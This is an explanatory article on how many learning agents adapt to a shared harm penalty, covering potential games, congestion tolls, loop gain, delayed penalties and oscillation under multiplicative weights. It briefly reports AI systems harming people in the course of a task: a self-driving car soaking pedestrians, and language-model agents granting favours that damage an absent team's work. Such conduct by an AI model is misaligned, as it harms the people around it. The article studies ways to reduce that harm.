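# Oscillation and instability when many AI agents adapt to a shared harm penalty at once

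## What does it mean for many agents to learn against one harm penalty?

One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor is a brief nuisance, but several doing it at once block the corridor for the people who work there. To discourage this harm, a designer can give every robot a penalty based on how badly the robots collectively block the corridor. If the robots learn, they all begin adjusting to the penalty, often at the same time. The blockage may then fall and stay low. It may also get worse, move to a part of the building where nobody measures it, or come and go as the corridor alternates between jammed and empty. The outcome depends largely on the size of the penalty, how strongly each robot reacts to it, and how many robots react together.

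The warehouse case comes from *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024). Each robot has its own task, and its reward for that task depends only on its own actions. The model also leaves out robots getting in each other's way, so without a penalty each robot could plan as if it were alone in the building. The model accounts for blocking the corridor only through a joint penalty, which rises with the number of robots carrying large shelves through the same corridor. The penalty therefore makes the robots depend on each other, even though their tasks are independent.

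### From one agent to many

The blocked corridor is a side effect, meaning harm that an agent's task reward does not account for. Research on side effects began with single agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys that work and traces the problem to models that leave out part of the world. One of its examples is a self-driving car that drives through puddles at speed to travel fastest, and soaks pedestrians. Another is a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. The remedies it reviews also concern one machine at a time, such as adding a penalty to its reward or penalising it for every change it makes to its surroundings.

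Saisubramanian and colleagues listed the multi-agent case among the open questions, since existing studies had looked at the effects of one agent's actions. They also pointed to a difficulty that persists. Feedback about harm may cover the agents' joint action, and someone then has to work out whose behaviour caused the harm.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, splits the joint penalty into individual ones. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give an example of why this might help. Three robots are carrying a single load towards an obstacle, and one should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three are held equally responsible for the coming collision, their corrections conflict and the load doesn't move.

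A penalty can also work partly by making agents do less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that grant each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Penalising the damaging favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the overall rate of granting favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Agents, rewards and the penalty

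A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour from round to round to raise its own reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) separates such an agent into a policy, which maps situations to actions, and a learning algorithm, which revises the policy based on the rewards received. Most learning algorithms have a learning rate, or step size, which sets how much the policy changes in one update for a given incentive. An agent with a large step size therefore reacts strongly to its latest experience.

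Let there be N agents, numbered from 1 to N, and let i stand for any one of them. Agent i earns a task reward r_i. All the agents together cause a joint harm H. The penalty rate λ is the amount of reward an agent loses per unit of harm charged to it, and η is the step size. Under a shared harm penalty, the payoff of agent i is

r_i − λH.

Every agent receives the full penalty λH, not a 1/N share of it, even if it does nothing. For Zheng and colleagues, λ is a multiplier that training raises whenever the average harm exceeds a budget, but the simplest case keeps λ fixed.

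### A running example

Suppose each agent chooses an activity level x_i of zero or more, for instance how many shelves it takes through the corridor per hour. Each unit of activity earns the agent v. Let S be the sum of all the agents' levels, and let the joint harm be H = S²/2. The payoff of agent i is then

v·x_i − (λ/2)S².

The square makes each extra unit of activity more harmful than the last, so the incentive to hold back grows in direct proportion to S. It is a convenient choice because it keeps the algebra short, but it does not fit every harm. In their experiments, Rustagi and Saisubramanian used a logarithmic penalty, which is nearly flat between ten and eleven robots, reasoning that one more robot hardly matters in a corridor that ten already block. With that penalty, the incentive to hold back weakens as the crowd grows.

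Consider an agent that raises its level slightly while the others stay put. It gains v per unit of extra activity. Its charge grows by λS per unit, because λS is the slope of (λ/2)S². The net incentive is therefore

v − λS.

When S is below v/λ, this is positive, and every agent does better by being more active. When S is above v/λ, every active agent does better by cutting back. S = v/λ is the only point at which no agent gains by changing its own level alone.

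A joint choice with that property is a Nash equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to what the others do in the second. He defined an equilibrium as a combination that counters itself, and proved that one exists in every game with finitely many players and finitely many basic strategies, provided players may randomise. The theorem does not directly cover the running example, because activity levels there vary continuously, but the algebra above finds the equilibria.

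With ten agents, v = 1 and λ = 0.1, the equilibrium total is 10. If each agent is at level 1, it receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5, for a net payoff of −4. If one agent stops work, the total drops to 9, and that agent receives no reward and a penalty of 4.05. If it doubles its activity instead, it receives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 6.05. Its net payoff is −4.05 in both cases. No agent can improve its negative payoff alone, because most of its penalty comes from the activity of the other nine.

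The equilibrium condition fixes the total activity but not how it is divided among the agents, so one agent at level 10 with nine idle is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium total, v/λ, doesn't depend on the number of agents. Twenty agents would have the same total as ten, with half the activity each on average. The designer controls the outcome by setting λ. Doubling it halves the equilibrium total and cuts the harm to a quarter.

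All of this describes an equilibrium. Nash's definition does not cover how agents' behavior changes over time. A group of learning agents starts away from the equilibrium and has to reach it.

### Why the target moves

Agent i's best level is v/λ minus the total of all the other agents' levels. With the numbers above, agent i should choose 1 if the other nine levels add up to 9, and 4 if they add up to 6. Its best level becomes four times as large even though the warehouse, v and λ have not changed. The other nine agents are in the same position, and each is revising its level in response to a total that includes agent i's.

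Researchers call this the moving target problem. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), it distinguishes learning among many agents from learning alone, where an agent only needs to converge on one fixed best strategy. Maisonhaute and colleagues explain it with rock-paper-scissors. An agent facing an opponent that always plays rock should learn to play paper, but this stops being the best strategy once the opponent learns too.

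A shared penalty can also mislead an agent about the effect of its own actions. Suppose agent i raises its level from 1 to 1.5 in the same round in which the others cut their total from 9 to 8. The overall total falls from 10 to 9.5, and the charge on every agent falls from 5 to about 4.5. Agent i's penalty has fallen even though it has become more harmful, and an agent that learns only from its own payoffs could easily respond by raising its level further. Maisonhaute and colleagues give a similar case with a shared reward, in which one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, and the team's reward reinforces the walking away. The running example avoids this problem by letting agents respond to the incentive v − λS itself, changing x_i by η times that amount in each update. Real learners usually have to estimate the incentive, which makes learning harder for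 them than it is in the example.

How much the moving target matters depends on when each agent updates. In *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) separate the rule for which players revise their strategies in a given step from the rule for how they revise them. In a simultaneous update, all agents change behaviour in the same round, each responding to what the others did before. In a one-at-a-time update, only one agent changes, and the next agent to move sees the result. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (2021) describes a milder scheme, in which all players update together but each moves only part of the way towards its best reply.

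(Updating at the same time is not the same thing as acting at the same time. Robots can all drive through the warehouse at once and still take turns at revising how they drive.)

Timing alone can decide whether a group settles. Auletta and colleagues note that it is easy to construct games in which players who choose their best reply one at a time reach a Nash equilibrium, but the same players never settle if they all revise at once. The running example shows how this can start. Suppose the total is 8, with each of the ten agents at 0.8. One agent moving alone would go to 2.8 and restore the total to 10, but if all ten make that move together, the total rises to 28.

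### Four things that can happen

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats a group of adapting agents as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. The quantities are the agents' strategies, and the rules come from their learning algorithms and learning rates. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this system, but the system may not settle at one. Four outcomes matter for a harm penalty.

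The group may settle, with the total and the harm each approaching some level and staying near it. In the warehouse, the corridor that used to hold six shelf-carrying robots at busy times now holds one or two, week after week.

Displacement is a fall in penalized harm matched by a rise in harm elsewhere. Suppose sensors count the shelves in the corridor but don't cover the loading bay. The robots learn to go through the bay. The corridor clears, the penalty drops to nearly nothing, and the people who work in the bay can no longer get through. Displacement can look like settling to an engineer who watches only the penalty, because the robots' behaviour may well have stopped changing. The running example has one activity and one harm, so it cannot produce displacement unless the activity has a second place to go.

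Cycling means that the total keeps passing above and below its equilibrium without closing in on it. The corridor jams at ten o'clock, every robot incurs a heavy charge, and every robot learns to take the detour. At eleven the corridor is empty and carries no charge, so they all come back. The average total can hide these swings, though people in the corridor still meet the jams. A total that alternates between 5 and 15 has a mean of 10, the equilibrium value in the numbers above, but the mean of S²/2 is then 62.5 instead of 50. Cycles of this kind are well known in learning systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. A single agent using it reaches the best policy under modest conditions, while several agents whose interests partly conflict can cycle. Simple models of many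 learners can also become chaotic, with irregular swings and tiny differences at the start that lead to quite different paths, although the paper reports no known case of this in the frontier AI systems of early 2025.

The remaining possibility is growing harm, where each correction misses by more than the one before. A total of 11 is followed by 8, then 14, then 2. The error doubles each time and changes sign. Something like this happened on Amazon in 2011, when two simple pricing programs reacting to each other's prices drove the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars. Those programs did not learn, but the loop is the same. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which agents built on language models act independently on a market or reputation signal, and each action becomes part of the signal the next agent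 reads. In a warehouse, the number of robots limits the swings, so they eventually stop growing, quite possibly with the robots switching together between a full corridor and an empty one.

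## When does a shared penalty give all agents a common function to improve?

In the running example, every agent faces the same net incentive, v − λS, which is the slope of vS − (λ/2)S². An agent that raises its payoff by changing its own level therefore also raises this function of the total, S. The function peaks at S = v/λ, so all the equilibria have that total. Much of what theorists can prove about groups settling down depends on a function of this kind, and one exists for a shared harm penalty under a fairly mild condition.

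### Potential games

The idea comes from the study of traffic. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described what economists now call congestion games, in which each player picks a set of resources, such as the streets on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. He showed that every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

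The argument uses a single number for the whole group. Suppose a street costs each driver c(1) when one driver uses it, c(2) when two do, and so on. A street with k drivers contributes c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k), and the group's number is the total over all streets. When a driver changes streets, the old street's sum loses its last term, which is the cost the driver escapes, and the new street's sum gains a term, which is the cost the driver takes on. The group's number therefore changes by exactly as much as that driver's own cost.

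Monderer and Shapley turned this property into a general definition in *Potential Games* (1996). Write a for the joint choice of all agents, a_i for agent i's part of it and a_−i for everyone else's. A function Φ is an exact potential if, whenever agent i switches from a_i to b_i and the others stay put,

U_i(b_i, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i) = Φ(b_i, a_−i) − Φ(a_i, a_−i),

where U_i is agent i's payoff. This has to hold for every agent and every possible switch.

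With finitely many joint choices, the definition guarantees that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium if they revise one at a time and each moves only when it gains. Every move raises Φ, so the group can never return to a joint choice it has left and must eventually stop. It can stop only when no agent can gain by moving alone.

### The potential of a shared harm penalty

Let agent i receive r_i(a_i) − λH(a), as before. The candidate for a potential is

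Φ(a) = Σ_j r_j(a_j) − λH(a),

which is everyone's task reward added together, minus the penalty counted once. When agent i switches from a_i to b_i, its payoff changes by

r_i(b_i) − r_i(a_i) − λ[H(b_i, a_−i) − H(a_i, a_−i)].

The harm term in Φ changes by the same −λ[H(b_i, a_−i) − H(a_i, a_−i)]. In the sum of task rewards, agent i's term changes by r_i(b_i) − r_i(a_i), and the other terms stay the same because no other agent has moved. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in agent i's payoff, so Φ is an exact potential.

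The derivation assumes that each task reward depends only on the agent's own action. Otherwise, agent i's switch could also change r_j, and that change would affect Φ but not agent i's payoff. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's model meets this condition, but a real warehouse probably would not meet it exactly. The derivation places no restriction on H, so harm can jump at a threshold, level off, or depend on which robots are in the corridor as well as how many.

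Sandholm observed in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (1997) that Monderer and Shapley's games are exactly those in which each player's payoff is a common function plus a term that the player's own action cannot affect. Here the common function is Φ, and the extra term for agent i is minus the sum of the other agents' task rewards.

If λ is the rate at which the designer would trade harm against task reward, Φ is also the designer's objective. Φ differs from the sum of the agents' payoffs because that sum counts the penalty N times. With ten agents at level 1 in the running example, Φ is 10 − 5 = 5, while the payoffs add up to −40.

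### Other ways to charge

Under a marginal-harm charge, agent i pays only for the harm it adds, λ[H(a) − H(0, a_−i)], where 0 means that agent i stays idle. This differs from the full penalty by λH(0, a_−i), which agent i cannot influence, so its gain or loss from any switch is the same under both charges, and so is the potential. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls such a term nonstrategic because it changes what a player receives without changing which choice is better. In the running example with ten agents at level 1, the marginal-harm charge is 0.95 instead of 5, and each agent's net payoff is 0.05 instead of −4. Stopping work or doubling it would still lower an agent's net payoff by exactly 0.05.

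An equal split, in which each agent pays λH/N, may seem fairer, and it collects exactly λH. It also has a potential, but a different one:

Σ_j r_j(a_j) − (λ/N)H(a).

Splitting the penalty equally can let agents settle smoothly and reliably, but at too high a total, because it gives harm a weight N times too small. In the running example, the equilibrium total rises from v/λ to Nv/λ, so ten agents settle at 100 instead of 10 and cause 100 times the harm. The agents are also worse off. If they share the activity equally, each earns 10 and pays 50, whereas at a total of 10 each would have earned 1 and paid 0.5.

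Suppose instead that agents pay the full harm at different rates, so that agent i receives r_i(a_i) − λ_i H(a), with every λ_i above zero. Dividing each task reward by that agent's own rate gives

Ψ(a) = Σ_j r_j(a_j)/λ_j − H(a).

When agent i moves alone, its payoff changes by λ_i times the change in Ψ, so Ψ is a weighted potential. Ψ always changes in the same direction as the moving agent's payoff, though not by the same amount, so the argument about one-at-a-time revision applies unchanged.

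The outcome can still be far from what the designer wanted, because Ψ gives extra weight to the task rewards of lightly charged agents. If nine agents in the running example pay at rate 0.1 and the tenth at 0.05, the only equilibrium has the tenth agent at level 20 and the other nine idle. One discount doubles the total activity and quadruples the harm. (Some ways of dividing the blame leave no potential at all, exact or weighted.)

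### Testing for a potential

Monderer and Shapley gave a test that does not require guessing the potential first. It takes two agents and two actions for each. One agent switches actions, then the other does, and then each switches back in the same order. Each switch changes the payoff of the agent that made it. The game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes add up to zero on every such loop.

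Take two robots, A and B, that can each use a corridor or a detour. The corridor earns A a reward of 6 and B a reward of 5, and the detour earns either of them 3. The harm is 0 when the corridor is empty, 1 with one robot in it and 5 with two, and λ is 1. Under a shared harm penalty the payoffs are:

| | B in the corridor | B on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| **A in the corridor** | A: 1, B: 0 (Φ = 6) | A: 5, B: 2 (Φ = 8) |
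| **A on the detour** | A: 2, B: 4 (Φ = 7) | A: 3, B: 3 (Φ = 6) |

Both robots start on the detour. A enters the corridor and gains 2. B follows and loses 2. A returns to the detour and gains 1, and then B returns and loses 1. The four changes sum to zero, as expected.

Now suppose that A carries a wide load and loses 2 units of task reward whenever B is in the corridor with it, while B passes without delay. A's payoff when both use the corridor drops from 1 to −1. The four changes become +2, −2, +3 and −1, which sum to 2, so this game has no exact potential. If the robots delay each other equally and both lose 2, the changes are +2, −4, +3 and −1, which again sum to zero. Independent task rewards therefore guarantee a potential but aren't required for one, since a potential can also exist when agents interfere with each other, as long as the interference is suitably symmetric.

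For actions that vary continuously, the corresponding test uses derivatives. Take the slope of agent i's payoff in its own action and ask how fast that slope changes as agent j's action changes. The answer must be the same with i and j swapped:

∂²U_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²U_j/∂x_j∂x_i.

In the running example, both sides equal −λ. With individual penalty rates they are −λ_i and −λ_j, so the exact test fails, but it succeeds once each payoff is divided by its own rate. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives another test. He breaks a game into component games, each with its own set of active players (those whose choices matter), and shows that a potential exists exactly when all the active players in each component have the same payoff function. A shared harm penalty meets this condition because each task reward involves only one agent and the penalty is identical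 for all.

A game can fail the test by a little or a lot. Candogan and colleagues split any finite game into a nonstrategic part, a part with a potential, and a "harmonic" part in which the incentives run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the wide-load version of the table, the harmonic part contributes 0.5 to each of the four steps. Candogan and colleagues also show that if no payoff differs by more than ε from its counterpart in a potential game, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no agent in the actual game can gain more than 2ε by moving alone. This result describes where the equilibria lie, but it does not show that learning agents will reach them.

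### Pricing harm as it happens

Congestion games have a potential even without a penalty, but it usually differs from the total delay, which is the function we want drivers to reduce. On a street where the delay equals the traffic volume u, the continuous version of Rosenthal's sum is u²/2, while the drivers' total delay is u². Drivers choosing between streets therefore reduce a function that leaves out part of the delay they cause one another.

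A toll can correct this. If c(u) is the delay at volume u, one more driver adds u·c′(u) to the delay of the drivers already there. Charging that amount in the example raises each driver's cost from u to 2u, and the potential becomes u². As *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) sets out, the potential under this marginal-cost tax equals the total cost, so an equilibrium minimises the total cost. ("Nonatomic" means that there are so many drivers that no single one makes a noticeable difference.)

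Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, used such a toll for the case where the planner does not know how much each driver values the trip. The toll depends only on current traffic and each street's delay curve, so the planner can set it street by street without knowing the efficient traffic pattern. Older proposals, going back to the economist Arthur Pigou, fix the charge at the harm done in the efficient state. That makes the efficient state an equilibrium, but the planner must know that state in advance, and the fixed charge does not generally ensure that drivers will reach it.

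Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the method to games that have no potential to begin with. When drivers can choose their departure time, early drivers leave queues that delay late ones, but late drivers cannot delay early ones. The symmetry is missing, just as it was with the wide load. Let x_i be the share of the population that chooses action i, and F_i(x) the part of the payoff that depends on everyone's behaviour. Total payoff from that part is Σ_j x_j F_j(x), and its slope with respect to x_i is

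F_i(x) + Σ_j x_j ∂F_j/∂x_i.

The sum on the right is how a little more of action i affects everyone else, and it is negative when the action does harm. Sandholm's price for action i is that sum with its sign reversed. An agent that pays this price is left with a payoff equal to the slope of the total, so the total becomes the potential. Personal costs and benefits that depend only on an agent's own action add to the potential, for the same reason that the task rewards did earlier.

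This also works when the harm falls on outsiders, which is the case closest to a side effect. In Sandholm's pollution model, firms produce with two technologies. For each unit of output, they pay an amount equal to the environmental damage that one more unit from the same technology would currently cause. The potential is then the social surplus, which is the benefit to consumers and firms minus the damage.

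### Which learners the proof covers

Sandholm's theorem covers any learning process that meets four conditions. Behaviour must change smoothly enough that each starting point leads to a single path, and that path must stay within the feasible choices. Whenever the population is moving, growth in the use of actions must be positively correlated with their payoffs, on average across types of agent. Finally, the population may come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.

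These requirements are weak, and individual agents can make many mistakes without violating them. But they exclude some familiar rules, such as the replicator dynamic, a standard model of imitation in which an action that nobody uses stays unused however good it is. Sandholm can include this rule only if every action has some users at the start.

The main proof assumes continuous time. The potential rises at a rate equal to the sum, over all actions, of each action's payoff times the rate at which its use grows. Positive correlation makes this sum positive whenever the mix of actions is changing, so the potential keeps rising until the population reaches a set of equilibria.

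To conclude that the population reaches the best state, Sandholm also needs the total payoff from the agents' effects on each other to be concave. Roughly, a concave function curves downwards or runs straight, so it has no lower peak where the population could get stuck. Every equilibrium then maximises the total. For a shared harm penalty with continuously varying actions, the same conclusion follows if each task reward is concave and the harm is convex, meaning that it grows at a steady or increasing rate. The harm in the running example, S²/2, is convex.

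With a logarithmic penalty like the one in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments, agents that have a common function to improve can still get stuck at a low value of it. Suppose ten robots each decide whether to carry a shelf for a reward of 1, and every robot pays 5·ln(1 + n) when n of them carry. If all ten carry, a robot that stops gives up 1 and saves only about 0.48, so nobody stops. If none carry, the first to start would earn 1 and pay about 3.47, so nobody starts. Both are equilibria, but the common function, called the potential, is about −2 when all ten carry and 0 when none do.

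### Lower peaks and simultaneous moves

Small groups can settle short of the best outcome even when the harm is convex. In the two-robot table, the best outcome has A in the corridor and B on the detour, with Φ = 8. If B enters the corridor first, A does better by staying on the detour, and the pair stops at Φ = 7. To reach Φ = 8, both robots would have to switch routes, and neither gains by switching first. In a large population, a few agents of one type could enter the corridor as a few of the other left, but each of the two robots must take one route or the other.

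Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied congestion games with finitely many drivers. For each class of games, they calculated the largest possible ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest achievable total cost. When the cost of a road rises linearly with traffic, the ratio is 2.50 without tolls and 3.00 with marginal-cost tolls. For quadratic costs, the tolls raise it from 9.58 to 13.00. The tolls make the best equilibrium optimal, but they can also create or preserve worse ones. These ratios are worst cases, and the worst network depends on the number of drivers. Paccagnan and colleagues note that on a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows.

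Occasional mistakes can help a group leave a lower peak. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) models a finite number of agents who face a marginal-harm charge. One agent at a time revises its choice at random, picking each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T sets how often it errs. In the long run, the time the group spends at each joint choice is proportional to exp(Φ/T). The two robots would therefore spend about 85% of their time at the best equilibrium when T is 0.5, and about 99% when T is 0.2. But the less often agents err, the longer they may take to escape the worse equilibrium, so the long-run figures may do little to reassure a designer who cares about the harm done in the meantime.

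All these results apply to agents moving one at a time or to a population moving smoothly. The definition of a potential does not cover several agents taking large steps at once. If both robots start on the detour again, each would gain by entering the corridor alone, so both enter. Each would then gain by leaving alone, so both leave. If they keep choosing their best replies simultaneously, they alternate forever between these two states, both with Φ = 6, which is lower than at either equilibrium. In the earlier case of ten agents starting from a total of 8, one agent moving alone raises the potential from 4.8 to its maximum of 5, but all ten moving together lower it to −11.2 because their combined correction overshoots the equilibrium.

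Sandholm proved a version of his 2004 theorem for separate rounds. If the total payoff is concave, small enough steps bring the population as close as desired to the maximum total payoff and keep it there. The step size needed depends on how sharply the potential curves and how quickly the agents' reactions change as the population's behaviour shifts.

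## Why can agents overshoot even when they share a common function?

Two robots each send data on one of two radio channels. When they use the same channel, their signals interfere and both receive a shared harm penalty of 1. If they start on the same channel and update simultaneously, both switch channels every round forever and incur the penalty each time.

These robots can only correct by switching completely. The agents in the running example can make smaller corrections, so whether they settle depends on how large their combined correction is.

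### Loop gain

In one round, each of the N agents changes its level by η(v − λS). The total changes by N times as much:

S_next = S + ηN(v − λS).

Let e be the error, S − v/λ. Since v − λS equals −λe,

e_next = (1 − ηλN)e.

The loop gain, ηλN, is the size of the agents' combined correction in one round relative to the error they are correcting. If it is below 1, the group approaches the equilibrium from one side. At exactly 1, the group reaches the equilibrium in a single round. Between 1 and 2, the group overshoots every round, but by less each time. At 2, it overshoots by the same distance every round, and above 2 the overshoot grows, so the group settles only if the loop gain is below 2.

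Take v = 10, λ = 1 and η = 0.1, so that the equilibrium total is 10, and start the group at 8:

| Agents | Loop gain | Error multiplied by | Total in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 8, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 15 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, 11, 9.5, 10.25, 9.875 |
| 20 | 2 | −1 | 8, 12, 8, 12, 8 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, 13, 5.5, 16.75, 0 |

The last total is 0 because activity cannot be negative. If the 25 agents share the activity equally, they all stop in that round and all start again in the next, and the total then alternates between 0 and 25. The mean harm in this cycle is about 156, compared with 50 at the equilibrium.

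Each of these agents corrects only a tenth of the error per round. Agents that move straight to their best reply are far less stable, because ηλ is then 1 and the loop gain equals the number of agents. With two such agents the oscillation never dies out, and with three it grows.

When the harm is S²/2, the loop gain is the same at every level of activity, because marginal harm rises by one unit for each unit of activity. For other harms, the gain near the equilibrium is ηλN times the rate at which marginal harm rises there. A corridor that easily handles five robots but jams at ten has a low gain when it is quiet and a high gain when it is nearly full, and the penalty may hold it near full. Replacing the full penalty with a marginal-harm charge doesn't help, since both give the agents the same incentive.

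### What a late penalty does

So far, the agents have responded to the latest total. Suppose instead that the penalty reaches them one round late, so that each correction depends on the error before last. Writing g for the loop gain,

e_(t+1) = e_t − g·e_(t−1).

Solutions of the form z^t must satisfy z² − z + g = 0. When g exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex with magnitude √g, so the total swings around the equilibrium and the size of the swings is multiplied by √g each round. The swings die out only if g is below 1, so a single round of delay halves the limit on g from 2 to 1.

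The ten agents in the table have a loop gain of exactly 1. Without delay, they reach the equilibrium total of 10 in one round. With a one-round delay and a total of 8 in each of the first two rounds, the total cycles through 8, 8, 10, 12, 12, 10. When it first reaches 10, the agents are still responding to the previous round's total of 8, so they raise it to 12.

The limit falls as the delay grows, to about 0.62 with two rounds of delay and 0.45 with three. For long delays, the limit multiplied by the number of rounds approaches π/2, or about 1.57. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) derived the same constant for a continuous-time model in which a regulator punishes misbehaviour based on an outdated measure of how common it is. That model's equilibrium is always stable without delay. Past the limit, the model oscillates, but the oscillations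 stay bounded.

Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 runs for each condition. Memoryless agents following a simple threshold rule were stable in every run without delay. At delays of eight steps or more, the share of these agents misbehaving most seriously rose above 40% at some point in 96% of runs. For Q-learning agents, that share exceeded 40% in 66% of runs at a delay of 20. Itkin concludes that reacting at once to old signals causes the instability and that learning partly reduces it, because learners remember past punishment. That may be right, but learning also seems to have caused some swings, since only about 42% of the Q-learning runs were stable even without delay.

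Traffic and computer networks can also oscillate when agents act on delayed information. In the two-road model of *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), swings in traffic between the roads die out if the delay in drivers' information is below a critical value. Above that value, they grow until both roads are congested. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) describes how computers choosing between two network paths converge when their cost information is current but can oscillate when it is stale.

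Simultaneous updating works rather like a delay, even if the penalty arrives instantly, because each agent acts on a total from before the others moved.

### Two routes and a standard learning rule

Overshoot is not limited to the simple update rule in the running example. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) found that it also occurs under multiplicative weights, one of the most widely used learning rules. That paper extends earlier work on two agents, *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017).

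Their basic model has two routes and a population of size N, made up of agents too small to matter individually. Here x is the share of the population on route 1. Route 1 costs αNx and route 2 costs βN(1 − x), with α + β = 1. The costs are equal when x = β, so β is the equilibrium share, which Chotibut and colleagues call b.

These costs can be read as charges for harm. If the harm on each route grows with the square of its load, as in the running example, and equals

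½[α(Nx)² + β(N(1 − x))²],

then one more agent on route 1 adds αNx to it. The cost of each route is therefore a marginal-harm charge with a penalty rate of 1. This harm is also the common function with its sign reversed, and it is lowest at x = b. The equilibrium is the best possible outcome, and there is no worse equilibrium to get stuck in.

Under multiplicative weights, each agent chooses its route at random and revises the probabilities after every round. It multiplies the probability of each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's latest cost, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number ε, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Putting the two costs into this rule gives

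x_next = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))), where a = N·ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For small ε, a is roughly εN, the learning rate times the size of the population.

The threshold is easiest to find from the odds of taking route 1, x/(1 − x). One update multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x − b)), so the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b). Close to the equilibrium, a small error e in the share shifts the log-odds by about e/(b(1 − b)). The update therefore turns e/(b(1 − b)) into e/(b(1 − b)) − ae, and multiplying through by b(1 − b) gives

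e_next ≈ [1 − ab(1 − b)]e.

The loop gain is ab(1 − b), and the limit is 2 once more. The equilibrium is stable if a is below

2/(b(1 − b)),

and above that value it repels the population. For an even split, with b = 0.5, the threshold is 8. For b = 0.7 it is about 9.5, and for b = 0.9 about 22.

Chotibut and colleagues' explanation of the instability is much like that for the two radio channels. Everyone on the overcrowded route has a reason to leave, and because they "all act in unison", a large enough group overcrowds the other route. This happens at any fixed learning rate, however small, if the population is large enough. They describe that population size as the system's carrying capacity.

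A higher penalty rate lowers this capacity. Charging λ per unit of harm multiplies both costs by λ, so a becomes λN·ln(1/(1 − ε)). With an even split, a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty rate of 1, the routes can handle about 800 agents. Doubling the penalty rate to 2 reduces that to about 400. The higher rate has no benefit here, because doubling both costs doesn't change the equilibrium split.

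In the running example, raising the penalty λ from 1 to 2 cuts the harm at equilibrium to a quarter of its previous level. But it also raises the loop gain for fifteen agents from 1.5 to 3, so they never reach that equilibrium. An engineer who responds to a jammed corridor with a heavier penalty could easily make the jams worse.

### The two-round cycle

Chotibut and colleagues proved that when the split is even and a is above 8, the population ends up alternating between two shares, σ and 1 − σ, from almost every starting point. The exceptions are the equilibrium itself and a countable set of shares from which the population lands exactly on it.

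In such a cycle, each update turns the log-odds into their own negative, which requires

2·ln(σ/(1 − σ)) = a(σ − 0.5).

With a = 10, σ is about 0.145. When 14.5% of the agents are on route 1, the odds of taking it are about 0.17 to 1. Route 2 is so crowded that one update multiplies those odds by about 35, to 5.9 to 1, and route 1's share rises to 85.5%. The next update brings it back to 14.5%.

A population that starts at 0.51, almost at the equilibrium, moves to 0.485, then to 0.522 and 0.466. By the thirteenth round it is at 0.146. The swings stop growing because the rule changes probabilities very little once they are close to 0 or 1.

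The cost of the cycle depends on the variance of x, meaning the average squared distance from b. Chotibut and colleagues showed that the average total cost, divided by its minimum, is

1 + variance/(b(1 − b)).

Total cost is twice the harm defined above, so the same ratio applies to the harm. At a = 10 the variance is about 0.126, and the harm is about 50% above its minimum. At a = 20 the share alternates between about 0.7% and 99.3%, and the harm is 97% above its minimum. In the limit of a very large population, everyone switches route every round and the harm is twice its minimum, the most any split of the traffic can cause.

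Overshooting does much more damage when harm rises more steeply with load. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies two identical routes whose cost rises with the pth power of the load. As the parameter a grows, the average total cost of the two-round cycle approaches 2^p times the minimum, which is 4 times for quadratic costs and 16 times for fourth-power costs. The loop gain also grows with N^p, so doubling the population multiplies it by 16 when costs rise with the fourth power.

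### Uneven splits and chaos

If the two routes have different costs, a two-round cycle again appears first above the threshold. As a rises further, the cycle doubles to four rounds, then eight, and so on, which is called period doubling. With b = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues computed paths that settle when a is low, repeat every two rounds and then every four as a rises, and do not repeat at all when a is higher still.

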